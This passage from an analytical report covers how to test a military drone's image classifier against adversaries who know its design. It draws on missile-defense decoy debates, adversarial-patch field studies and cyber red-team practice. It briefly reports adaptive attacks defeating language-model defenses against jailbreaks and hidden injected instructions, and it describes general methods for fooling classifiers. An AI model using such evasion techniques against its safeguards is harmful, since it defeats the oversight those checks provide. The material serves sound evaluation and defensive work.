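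The Department of Defense's 2020 and 2024 instructions also direct programs to emerging or projected threats. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that programs consider future threats when they set critical intelligence parameters, the levels of foreign capability that should raise an alarm. The Department of the Air Force's 2025 instruction focuses analysis on the future threat, especially adversaries' research and their "emerging and disruptive technologies". It applies the word "reactive" to US programs that adjust too late, not to adversaries.

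A reactive threat that hasn't appeared yet is also a projected one in the ordinary sense, so these rules permit the laboratory. But a planner could comply by listing only threats the enemy would have built anyway. The 1986 format made that harder because it required an entry under the heading for reactive threats.

### Balloons and warheads

Missile defense is the most complete public precedent for testing against a reactive threat. Since the late 1990s, officials and scientists have argued about countermeasures that an enemy would have little reason to build unless the United States built a defense.

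The US system against long-range missiles is designed to destroy the warhead in mid-flight, above the atmosphere. An interceptor releases a *kill vehicle*, a small craft with infrared sensors that steers itself into the target. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can therefore release balloons along with the warhead, and the defense must then work out which object is dangerous, a task engineers call *discrimination*. The drone's classifier similarly has to label an object from limited sensor data while the enemy decides what the object looks like.

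US intelligence agencies have forecast reactive threats from what a country could do, without waiting to observe the countermeasures themselves. In the 1999 estimate *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States Through 2015*, the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' judgments, expected countries that developed ballistic missiles to develop responses to US defenses as well. It judged that North Korea, Iran and Iraq would probably begin with available technologies such as simple balloon decoys, chaff, radar-absorbing material and low-power jammers, and could have countermeasures ready by the time they flight-tested their missiles. It also judged that Russia and China had many countermeasures and were probably willing to sell the technology.

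A group of physicists and engineers then worked out how such a country might do this. *Countermeasures* (2000), by Andrew Sessler, John Cornwall, Bob Dietz and colleagues, examined three designs in detail for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Security Studies Program at MIT. An attacker with chemical or biological weapons could divide them among many small bomblets and release these early in flight, giving the defense too many targets. An attacker with a nuclear warhead could surround it with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen, so that the kill vehicle's infrared sensors wouldn't detect it until too late. The third design used balloons.

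Making a balloon that looks exactly like a warhead is difficult, but the study pointed out that an attacker can instead make the warhead look like a balloon. The warhead goes inside a metal-coated balloon, which the missile releases among many empty ones. The balloons can have different shapes and temperatures, so that none stands out. The defense may measure every balloon accurately and still not know which to hit, because its sensors detect only the surfaces. The study recommended that the Pentagon show that the system worked against realistic countermeasures before deciding to deploy it.

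### What the tests contained, and what the Pentagon replied

In two missile defense flight tests in 1997 and 1998, sensors flew past a mock warhead and a group of decoys, but no intercept was attempted. When intercept attempts began in October 1999, the Pentagon cut the decoys to a single large balloon, which was much brighter in infrared than the mock warhead. The interceptor hit the warhead on that first attempt. Critics replied that the test had assumed an unusually cooperative enemy, since the balloon looked different from the warhead and the defenders knew in advance what both would look like.

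Philip Coyle, who then directed the operational test office, reported in August 2000 that the test targets did not represent the full range of threats the system was meant to handle. Later tests used more decoys, but in 2002 the Missile Defense Agency began to classify the details. Since then outsiders have had little basis for judging how well the decoys represent real threats.

Pentagon officials responded that the first version of the system needed to handle only a small attack with simple countermeasures, and that later versions would deal with harder ones. They argued that early tests had to establish whether one object could hit another at such speeds at all, and that it made sense to add complications afterward. They also said outside critics didn't know the classified details of what the sensors could distinguish.

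Leaving decoys out of early tests is reasonable during development. A team that can't hit a lone warhead will learn little from adding twenty decoy balloons, just as the drone's engineers should check that the classifier finds an unpainted tank before they paint one. But success in these tests doesn't show that the system will work against an enemy who has balloons. The argument about secrecy may well be true, but nobody without a clearance can check it.

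### If they can build the missile, they can build the decoy

The critics' central argument is that decoys are much easier to build than the missile that carries them. A country that can put a nuclear warhead on a long-range missile has built large rocket engines, made the stages separate, guided the warhead toward a target thousands of kilometers away and protected it from the heat of reentry. A decoy balloon that has to work only in space needs no engine, guidance or heat shield, and the principles are in the open literature. The country also has a strong motive to build decoys, because the missile is worth much less if the defense can stop it. The critics concluded that planners should expect decoys with the first missiles, even if no intelligence agency has seen one.

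One objection is that a state may be able to build decoys that don't work. Decoy balloons have to leave the missile at the right moment, inflate and stay close to the right temperature. In a US test in July 2000, the decoy balloon failed to inflate, even though the US had more experience with the problem than any other country. A new missile state would want to flight-test its decoys, but the US might observe those tests. If the state skipped them, its deterrent would depend on decoys that had never flown.

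The attacker also doesn't know exactly what the defense can measure. A decoy might match a warhead in infrared but be recognizable on radar by its wobble. Defenders can improve their sensors and software too, so a test that lets only the attacker react is unfair. If a program had to defeat every response a clever physicist could imagine, it would never pass a test.

Hiding the warhead in a balloon answers part of these objections, because the attacker no longer has to imitate a warhead that the defense knows well. The attacker can also do some of the work on the ground, in a vacuum chamber. But the objections show that an attacker's first decoys might fail, and that testers need to limit the responses they consider. They don't justify leaving simple decoys out of tests, especially after the government's own analysts had forecast them. Nearly all adversaries with ballistic missiles have since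 devised ways to confuse missile defenses, according to a 2017 US intelligence assessment that GAO cites.

Progress against decoys has been slow. GAO reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found in 2010 that the Missile Defense Agency lacked adequate plans to improve discrimination between warheads and decoys and might fall behind enemy countermeasures. In 2012 the National Research Council found that the agency had not followed through on earlier efforts and had lost much of its expertise. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) still treats countermeasures as an unresolved problem for defenses that intercept missiles in mid-flight. It concludes that a reliable defense against even a few relatively unsophisticated long-range missiles remains a daunting challenge, and that many of the hard problems will probably persist for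 the next 15 years.

The argument also applies to the drone, with some differences. An institute that can train a good classifier has most of the skills needed to design a pattern against one. With a copy of the drone's classifier, it can do most of its testing indoors. It would still have to test the paint outside, but a painted tank behind a fence is easier to hide than a missile launch. The objection about flight tests is therefore weaker for the institute than for the missile state. But the drone's contractor may be able to retrain the classifier in weeks, while a new kill vehicle takes years.

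### Threat models without the intelligence agencies

If testers can't wait to observe a threat, someone has to decide what to assume about it. The Missile Defense Agency largely did this itself, using the exceptional freedom from normal acquisition rules it was given in 2002. GAO's audit shows the problems this can cause.

The agency starts with intelligence assessments of foreign missiles and builds *threat models*, computer descriptions of how each missile flies and how it looks to a sensor. It then combines the characteristics of selected models into ranges, which it calls a "parametric threat space". Each radar or interceptor program must handle an assigned part of that space. The method lets designers cover combinations of characteristics that no known missile has. Intelligence officials accepted that the agency needed to explore capabilities beyond those they had observed in specific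 adversaries.

The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. Agency officials suggested that the intelligence agencies lacked expertise in what future threats could do. Intelligence officials replied that they excelled at this kind of analysis. They also complained that they could not see the threat space, the parameters or the test cases, which they would have helped choose on most large programs.

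Department policy generally requires the Defense Intelligence Agency to validate such models, but it had not validated any of the many that the Missile Defense Agency had developed since 2004, partly for practical reasons. The intelligence agencies' own models didn't fit the missile agency's simulations, and they lacked the staff to produce as many detailed models as it wanted. They were willing to validate its models if they could see how its engineers had built them, but the missile agency considered that access impractical.

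A program that invents its own enemy might make that enemy too weak. GAO cites a 2008 article from the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that had worked on these models. The article warned that acquisition pressures could lead modelers to tailor the threat to whatever design was feasible at the time. The drone's contractor could make its imagined laboratory unrealistically weak, perhaps by giving it an old copy of the classifier and two days to work. This could happen as easily as the problem program managers often worry about, an unrealistically strong attacker.

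The missile agency also uses its threat models to develop the software that picks out the warhead, and selects models from the same collection for tests. If the modelers failed to imagine a certain decoy, the software won't be prepared for it, but the test results could still look excellent because the simulation won't contain that decoy either. This problem is well known to people who build classifiers, which often do better on pictures that resemble their training data than on anything new.

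Threat assessments were also delayed. Foreign missile flight tests rose from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016, and each new missile led to requests for a technical assessment that could take a year or more. At the same time, the agencies were replacing their old reports with the new modules. In 2019 the missile agency was still waiting for updated assessments of six countries, which it had requested in 2016 and 2017. Meanwhile, it based some design decisions on assessments written between 2014 and 2016. It wanted annual updates, although policy required them only every two years, and two of the intelligence centers said an annual schedule was unrealistic with the staff they had.

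The agency had added to the delay by keeping separate priority lists for countries and for missiles. Many of the same analysts worked on both, and they couldn't tell whether a country's module mattered more than data on a new missile. GAO recommended that the department use a single ranking, involve intelligence agencies more in decisions about threats, and validate the models. The department agreed with all three and pointed to work already under way, but GAO thought the department needed to do more.

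Relations between the missile agency and the intelligence agencies had begun to improve. In April 2018 the missile agency's director criticized its culture of tolerating inadequately vetted models. The two sides met five times that year to discuss validation and drew up a plan for the missile agency to use parts of the intelligence agencies' models and build others with them. The missile agency also intended to include a few of the intelligence agencies' missile trajectories in a coming ground test. The two sides agreed that they could set up a way to produce intelligence-based countermeasure assessments if someone paid for it.

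Nine months after the audit, the Department of Defense's 2020 instruction on acquisition intelligence made the missile agency's director and the heads of the military departments responsible for overseeing how programs use threat intelligence, rank their requests for it, and deal with gaps. TETRA, the joint threat resource group, reviewed the missile defense threat report in fiscal 2025, so a group outside the program now examines the document. Neither development shows whether the Defense Intelligence Agency has started to validate the threat models.

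## Attackers who know the design and optimize against it

A threat model for the laboratory that wants to hide tanks from the drone has to describe people working on a problem, whereas a missile threat model describes an enemy by measurements such as a missile's speed and temperature. Testers must decide what the attackers know about the classifier, what they can do with it, and how hard they try. A single scale from weak attackers to strong ones would hide these differences, because an attacker can have a complete copy of a model and make poor use of it.

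### Knowledge, access and effort

*Knowledge* is what the attacker has learned about the system, including the classifier's architecture (the general form of its calculation), its parameters, its training images, and any defenses the contractor has added. A *design-aware attacker* knows some or all of this. Attackers can get this knowledge through espionage, from captured equipment, or from open-source components the contractor used.

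*Access* is what the attacker can do to the system and how much of its response they can see. Without a captured drone to experiment on, the institute might have to paint a tank, wait for a drone to fly over, and see whether the tank is shelled. Access also covers where the attacker can interfere. A tank crew can alter only the tank, while someone who has broken into the drone's video link can alter every pixel.

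*Effort* is how thoroughly the attacker searches for a change that works. It depends on computing power, time, skill and the number of attempts.

The usual names for attacks describe knowledge and access, and leave the amount of effort open.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Access to the model | What the effort goes into |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Complete, including parameters and defenses | A private copy, with no limit on use | Searching for the most damaging change |
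| Partial-knowledge | Some, such as the architecture or an older version | Varies | Guessing the rest, then searching |
| Query-only | Little or none | Can submit inputs and see outputs | Learning from the outputs |
| Transfer | Little or none | None before the attack | Building similar models and attacking those |

Query-only and transfer attacks are both black-box attacks, which aren't always much weaker than white-box ones. *ColorFD* (2026) describes a query-only attack that puts four plain colored patches on each aircraft in an overhead picture. In digital tests, it made one common detector (a model that both finds and labels objects in a picture) miss 80 percent of 407 aircraft. Two white-box attacks made the same detector miss 78 and 59 percent. The exact ranking doesn't mean much, because the inventors of a new attack may tune it more carefully than its rivals, but the query-only attack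 clearly wasn't much weaker.

A white-box attack can also fail because the attacker's search was poor. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals to hide vehicles from several models that mark which pixels of an overhead picture belong to a vehicle. Against one model, their decal succeeded in only 0.5 percent of pictures, hardly better than a decal with no attack in it. They then noticed that their search had been getting worse as it ran, repaired it, and reached 5.9 percent. That rate is still low, but a tester who had stopped at the first result would have overestimated the model's resistance to the attack.

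The right attack for a test depends on the system. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) treats attacks that rely on seeing a system's decisions as the most relevant and representative threat to real-world AI. That makes sense for an online service that anyone can query. The institute would probably have to use a transfer attack against the drone until it captured a drone or stole the files.

### The worst loss over a permitted set of changes

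Suppose *f* is the classifier, *x* is a picture and *y* is the correct label. The loss, ℓ, is 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong and 0 if it gets it right. An attacker may add a change δ to the picture, chosen from a set Δ of permitted changes. For the drone, Δ might contain every pattern that the institute could paint on a hull. The classifier's worst-case loss is then

$$R(f,\Delta)=\operatorname*{average}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

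Calculating *R* would require finding the most damaging permitted change for each picture, then averaging the results over all of them. If *R* is 0.3, a perfect attacker can fool the classifier on 30 percent of the pictures.

Nobody can try every change. In the toy classifier described earlier, the attacker could shift each of 10,000 pixels up or down by 0.01. That alone allows 2^10,000 combinations, a number with about 3,000 digits. Testers who use a fixed list try only a few changes, δ₁ to δₖ. Since all of these belong to Δ,

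$$\max_{i\le k}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta_i),\,y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

for every picture, and the same holds for the averages. The measured loss is therefore a lower bound. If the drone's testers try 20 patterns and together these fool the classifier on 5 percent of the pictures, the worst-case loss is at least 5 percent. It might be 6 percent or 100 percent. More patterns can raise the bound but never turn it into an upper limit. For that, someone has to prove something about the model itself, and researchers have managed this only for some models and narrowly defined changes.

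An optimizing attack also gives a lower bound, since no practical search is sure to find the worst change. But information gained from this particular classifier guides each new attempt, so the attack usually gets much closer to the worst change than a list of the same length written beforehand.

Testers can also understate the loss when they combine their results. Suppose they test two patterns on ten pictures, and one fools the classifier on pictures 1 to 3 while the other fools it on pictures 4 to 6. If the testers report only the best result from a single pattern, the loss is 30 percent. If they count every picture on which at least one pattern succeeds, it is 60 percent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends the second method, which matches the formula.

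A tank crew has a harder job than the formula assumes, though, because it can't repaint the hull between one video frame and the next. It has to choose one pattern and hope that it works in most pictures. The loss that such a crew can cause is

$$P(f,\Delta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \operatorname*{average}_{(x,y)}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

which is never larger than *R*. The two numbers can be far apart. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, the attack succeeded in all 24. A single decal designed to work on every vehicle, from every height, succeeded in 42 percent of them. So *R* is the right measure for an enemy inside the drone's video link, and *P* is better for an enemy with paint. A tester who quotes the first number as evidence about painted tanks is exaggerating the threat.

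Both numbers depend on Δ, which in a test plan comes from the attacker budget (the stated limits on what the attacker knows and can do).

### The enemy knows the system

After more than a century of debate, cryptographers mostly agree that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers, including that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, and that its users could change the key whenever they liked. Claude Shannon likewise assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that "the enemy knows the system being used".

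Kerckhoffs's principle is that an army shouldn't rely on the enemy's ignorance of how its cipher system works. An army gives its cipher equipment to hundreds of units, and sooner or later somebody will lose a machine or sell a manual. Replacing the whole system might take years, so it is safer to put all the secrecy into a short key, which the army can change the same day. The principle doesn't imply that the enemy will know the design, or that armies should publish it.

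Much of this applies to the drone. The army wants several thousand drones, each carrying a copy of the classifier, and some will crash in enemy-held territory. The testers should therefore measure how well the classifier performs against an attacker who has a copy, even if the army has good reason to hope that no attacker will get one.

But a trained model has no equivalent of a cipher's key. Its parameters look a little like one, since they are a long list of numbers that the army wants to keep secret. If an enemy steals a cipher key, the army picks a new one at random, and the enemy can't learn anything about it from the old one. If an enemy steals the parameters, the contractor has to retrain the classifier, someone has to test it again, and the army has to install it on every drone. Even then, the new parameters aren't independent of the old ones. The contractor would probably train on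 much the same pictures, so the new classifier may learn many of the same regularities, and the institute's old pattern may still work.

It is hard to predict how well retraining would work. *VFACamou* (2026) reports a clothing pattern designed to hide a person from one detector. In digital tests it succeeded 93 percent of the time against that detector, and between 40 and 96 percent against seven others. But one of the decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed lost most of its effect on a closely related model. Its success rate, after subtracting the effect of an ordinary decal, fell from 15 percent to 3 percent. Retraining might therefore make an old pattern much less effective, but the army couldn't count on it, and the institute could start work on a new pattern as soon as it captured another drone.

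It is risky to apply the cryptographers' pass mark to image classifiers. Good ciphers withstand enemies who know everything but the key, but no known image classifier comes close to that against a capable attacker with a full copy. If the operational test office rejected every classifier that a design-aware attacker could fool, it might have to reject them all, and the test would no longer help anyone choose between a fairly good classifier and a terrible one. It would be more useful to report how much the attacker had to know and how long the attack took. The army could then decide how much protection its secrecy provides.

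### Defenses that passed their tests

The contractor might add a defense to the classifier, perhaps a filter meant to recognize painted patterns. The new version might then defeat every pattern from last year's test, but there is good evidence that this result shouldn't reassure the testers.

Athalye and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. The attacks defeated six completely and one partially.

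Many researchers responded by including adaptive attacks in their own tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defenses, most of which had been tested this way. All thirteen performed far worse than their designers had reported, because the designers hadn't attacked them hard enough.

In discussing one of these defenses, Tramèr and colleagues write that testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defense is only a sanity check, because "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard". They add that an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defense. If the two do equally well, the adaptive attack is probably poor. So if the drone's testers found that patterns designed against the new filter worked no better than last year's patterns, they should look for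 a fault in their own search before concluding that the filter works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested twelve defenses for language models. The defenses were meant to stop users from talking a model out of its rules, or to stop the model from obeying instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original tests had reported success rates near zero. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly observes that many academic tests still use attacks that don't adapt, and that an attacker who knows the defense will probably optimize against it.

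These studies have limits as evidence about weapons. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three of the large ones, and the people who wrote them are among the best in the world at this work, which the institute's staff may not be. The attackers could also work directly on digital inputs and make as many attempts as they wanted. Still, the studies show that a good score against a fixed set of attacks predicts very little about how a defense will perform against an attacker who sees it first. This was true for image classifiers in 2018 and 2020 and for language models in 2025, even though competent people had designed the tests in good faith.

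### From the computer to the car park

The published field tests on vehicles seen from above disagree about how much of an attack survives outdoors.

Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2021) carried out the most successful attack of this kind on real vehicles in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. With full knowledge of a car detector, they designed patterns against it, printed them on coated paper and put them on or around three cars. They filmed the cars in a side street and a car park, and measured the detector's confidence that each car was there. Patterns on the roof cut that confidence by 66 to 80 percent in the side street and by 25 to 79 percent in the car park. Digital tests had predicted cuts of 71 and 88 percent, respectively. The side-street attack was therefore almost as effective in the field as in the digital tests, although the two measures differ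 slightly and allow only a rough comparison.

The researchers had the advantage of designing that attack's patterns from pictures of the same two places, which an enemy tank crew on the move couldn't do. They also compared the patterned cars with bare ones, so some of the drop in confidence may have come from having a large sheet of paper on the roof. In their digital tests, random patterns cut confidence by 29 percent in the side street and 51 percent in the car park.

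Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at RAND, a US research organization that does a lot of defense work, tested patterns designed to fool object detectors in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). The patterns badly damaged the detectors in digital tests. One detector's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.14 with a small pattern and to 0.02 with a large one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then had a drone follow a Jeep around a desert property in California, usually from 400 feet (about 120 meters), with patterns four feet wide on the Jeep's roof or beside its route. They found no video frame in which a pattern worked as intended. They concluded that such attacks don't pose a serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time.

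The patterns did fail, but the search for them was fairly weak. The researchers made eight patterns and prepared only one for changes in size. In one digital test, shrinking a pattern by about a tenth removed its effect entirely. The mismatch in the desert was much larger. In the satellite pictures used to design some of the patterns, a pattern covered an area 48 meters wide, and the printed version was about 40 times smaller. Preparing a pattern for changes in size didn't help, and the researchers suspected that even a much bigger effort would struggle. They also acknowledged that their resources were limited. The institute could paint a tank, fly its own drone over it, and keep trying for months.

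Most of the recent tests use scale models, which are cheaper than cars and don't need permission from an aviation authority. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a full-body camouflage pattern succeeded 77 to 82 percent of the time in simulation and 66 to 73 percent of the time on a 1:18 scale car, though the cameras weren't always overhead. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) uses 1:24 scale cars for its real-world tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports complete success after projecting pictures of camouflaged vehicles onto small 3D-printed scenes, but it used few test pictures. The query-only attack in *ColorFD* hid all four model aircraft in a test with colored paper and a fixed camera.

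Shrestha and colleagues measured which colors their printer could produce and limited the search to them. They put the decals on two die-cast vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to flying heights of roughly 20 to 50 meters. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1 percent, but the attack never succeeded in the 21 usable pairs of photographs.

Although all 21 attempts failed, the sample is too small to show another complete failure. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^21. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is 13.3 percent, so the test can reasonably rule out only higher rates. If the simulation was exactly right, 21 straight failures would still happen about 7 percent of the time. The researchers say their result doesn't establish a gap between simulation and reality. They also saw one success at very close range but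 excluded it because it fell outside the simulated heights.

In their simulation, with the drone almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded 69 percent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 meters, but less than 4 percent of the time at 50 to 63 meters. A drone that flies higher gets a less detailed view of both the tank and the pattern.

| Study | What the researchers attacked in the field | Result in simulation | Result in the field |
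|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Real cars, roof patterns | Confidence down 71% (side street), 88% (car park) | Down 66–80%, 25–79% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Real Jeep in a desert | Large loss of accuracy | No effect in any frame |
| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* | Car at 1:18 scale | 77–82% success | 66–73% success |
| *ColorFD* | Four model aircraft | 80% of aircraft missed | All four missed |
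| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast vehicles | 12.1% success | 0 of 21 |

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) is left out of the table because its field results are repeated, with citation, from Du and colleagues, although Shrestha and colleagues count it as an independent field test. In its new digital tests, designed roof patterns reduced a detector's accuracy from 56 percent to 6 percent, but random patterns of the same size reduced it to 20 percent, so most of the loss came from simply covering the roof. Shrestha and colleagues found the same with four detectors, where an ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success. If the drone's testers don't also paint a tank with a meaningless pattern, they may attribute to the institute an effect that any crew could get without its help.

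In this group, *VFACamou* comes closest to a military field test. A drone filmed from changing angles and distances while a person in a printed shirt and trousers moved around outdoors. The paper reports that the clothing kept working against several detectors. A tank has a larger and stiffer surface than a shirt, which should make the institute's job easier, but its tracks, gun and hot engine could make it harder.

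On this evidence, an attack can lose anywhere from almost none to all of its strength when it is moved outdoors. Nobody has published a test of a well-resourced team that knows the system's design and has a real armored vehicle and several months to improve the paint. The drone's testers therefore can't determine from the literature how well such an attack would work, and a purely digital test would probably overstate the threat.

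### Attackers who don't bother

Many experienced people doubt that real attackers will learn a system's design and optimize against it. Much of the research on fooling classifiers limits the attacker to changes too small for a person to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would have to obey that limit, and found few. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign would find it easier to knock the sign over than to put a carefully designed sticker on it.

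Apruzzese, Anderson, Dambra and colleagues make the same point in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). (Laboratory attacks compute gradients to work out which small changes would increase a model's error.) In their case studies of machine learning in use, attackers get past it with simple tricks, such as altering the company logo on a fake login page. They say this is why many security teams haven't prioritized defenses against optimized attacks.

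Hartnett and colleagues add that low-tech ways of hiding vehicles and making decoys already exist, so an optimized pattern would be interesting mainly if it worked better. The tank crew could park in a barn, drive at night or pull a tarpaulin over the turret. None of these requires a stolen classifier, and a tarpaulin also works against a soldier watching the video, so a commander with a limited budget might reasonably choose tarpaulins over an optimized pattern.

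This is a strong argument for including simple tricks in every test, and the drone's testers would be foolish to try the laboratory's pattern without also trying a tank hidden in a barn. It is a weaker argument for leaving the pattern out. A tank can't shoot at anyone while it is hidden in a barn, but a painted pattern goes wherever the tank goes and needs no further work from the crew.

A state at war also has more reason than a criminal to optimize against a particular defense. A criminal can send a fake login page to a million people and succeed even if a filter catches most of the copies, so there is little reason to spend six months on one filter. A state at war faces thousands of identical drones and owns hundreds of tanks, so it can justify more work on a pattern that it can reuse across all of them. The gap between *R* and *P* limits this advantage, since a pattern that has to work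 on every tank from every angle is less effective than one made for a single picture, but the state doesn't need the pattern to work every time.

Some defense researchers also seem to find the idea worth pursuing. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB, was presented at a military communications conference in May 2026. It describes patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage, use fixed camouflage colors, and make people harder for detectors to find. With one set of colors, a detector's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26, and the patterns also worked against related detectors that the researchers hadn't used to design them. The paper treats such camouflage as a possible capability for friendly forces as well as a threat. The tests were all digital, and changing the colors afterward removed most of the effect, so an army couldn't print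 the pattern in just any colors. Still, it would be odd to assume that an adversary's researchers aren't considering this too.

### The price of a search

Simple attacks are attractive partly because a careful search is expensive. That may be changing.

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves the scheme's key strength. For a 128-bit key, that would reduce the attacker's work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64, some 18 billion billion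 times less. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day.

HAWK's designers had followed Kerckhoffs's principle and published everything, so the model was a design-aware attacker. The experts who reviewed the scheme had the same knowledge, so the difference lay in the search, which produced a new attack rather than a faster version of an old one. The model had human help, though. Willison (2026) quotes prompts from the project in which the person in charge keeps urging the model to look for something new, and remarks that models assume such problems are impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". Nobody had put HAWK into use, and Anthropic says that neither this attack nor another on a weakened version of the AES cipher affects any production system.

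In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which deals with attacks on real networks, said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC noted that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't already get. Earlier that month, the center's chief executive had similarly said that the danger came from old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

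On December 1 the NCSC published a more urgent post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this a significant step up in capability.

The November and December statements are compatible. The November statement describes what attackers were doing, which threat reports would call an observed threat. The December statement describes what the best models can do, which is good evidence for a projected threat. Attackers who can still get in through old weaknesses have no reason to pay for new ones, just as a tank crew has no reason to order special paint while its nets still work. If defenders fix the old weaknesses, or the drone can detect tanks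 through nets, the new methods become worth buying, and HAWK suggests that they may be cheaper than planners would have guessed a few years ago.

None of this evidence concerns painted vehicles, where the main obstacle was a shortage of skilled attention rather than computing power. Hartnett and colleagues designed their patterns on a desktop computer with one gaming graphics card, and *ColorFD* also needed only one card. But someone had to notice that the patterns were 40 times too small, or that a search was getting worse as it ran. AI systems that can spend 60 hours looking for a flaw in a signature scheme could plausibly help with that kind of work, but people would still have to paint the tank and fly a drone over it.

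The drone's testers can buy the same help. A few years ago, a program manager could have objected that imitating the laboratory would require a team of specialists the test organization didn't have. That objection is weakening about as fast as the cost of running the laboratory is falling.

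## How cyber testing gives attackers inside knowledge

Defense testers already have a way to represent attackers who know a system's design, but it was developed for networks and software. In a cyber test of a command system, the attacking team gets the system's diagrams beforehand and sometimes a working account. Testers can therefore supply the knowledge and access the laboratory would need. Effort is harder to supply because the few people with the necessary skills have many systems to attack.

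### The cooperative and adversarial assessments

The operational test office's 2025 guidebook on cyber testing divides the work into two stages. In the cooperative assessment, testers work with the program to study the system's architecture, computer configurations, and known weaknesses. In the adversarial assessment, a team portrays a validated threat and attacks the system while a working unit uses it for its mission.

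The cooperative assessment also serves as the attackers' reconnaissance. A real intruder might spend months mapping a network before doing any damage. The test team has much less time, so it starts from what the assessment found. In its procedures for cyber testing, DOT&E (2014) said the assessment should describe the system's security as fully as possible under operational conditions and replace reconnaissance where necessary.

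Suppose the soldiers using the drone see enemy tank positions on a tablet. The cooperative assessment might show that the tablet accepts updates from any laptop with the right password, and that the password is printed in the maintenance manual. In the adversarial assessment, the team could use that password on the first morning to send false tank positions to a unit planning an attack. The testers would then learn whether anyone notices, which is more useful than learning how long an outsider takes to find the manual.

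The two stages can be almost a year apart. According to the DOT&E report for fiscal 2025, the Marine Corps held the cooperative assessment of an amphibious vehicle with a 30mm cannon in June 2024 and the adversarial assessment in May 2025. In that time a contractor can fix problems found in the first stage, but the design can also change, so the attackers' inside knowledge may be out of date by the time they use it.

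### Where the attackers start

The guidebook has the team attack from different starting positions, which differ in how much access the attacker already has.

| Position | What the attacker starts with | Possible case for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | No account and no physical access | Someone attacking the radio link from several kilometers away |
| Nearsider | Physical access but no account | A cleaner who can plug a device into the tablet |
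| Insider | A legitimate account | A technician who loads new versions of the classifier |

Testers can use a white card to move an attacker further into a system. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (manual 5000.103, 2026) defines a white card as skipping parts of an attack to concentrate on the parts that interest the testers. Testers may do this because the system is too fragile or too important for a real break-in, or because they have tried to break in and failed but still want to see how the system and its users would respond to an intruder.

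A white card of this kind usually grants access. An umpire gives the team an account that everyone assumes the enemy stole, and the team carries out the rest of the attack for real. In the earlier drone example, by contrast, the white card replaced the attack, so the test covered only the operators' reaction. Testers could instead use a white card to declare that the institute has stolen the classifier, give the test team a copy, and let the team design a pattern. That test would show whether the pattern works, leaving open only whether the institute could have stolen the classifier.

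The guidebook also provides for periods of free play, when the team can leave the script and follow up whatever it finds. Manual 5000.103 similarly requires each plan for tests during design to define how far the team may move around inside the system and adapt to what happens, within safety and legal limits. A script can reveal only the weaknesses its writers thought of, and the same is true of testing an AI system against a fixed list of painted patterns.

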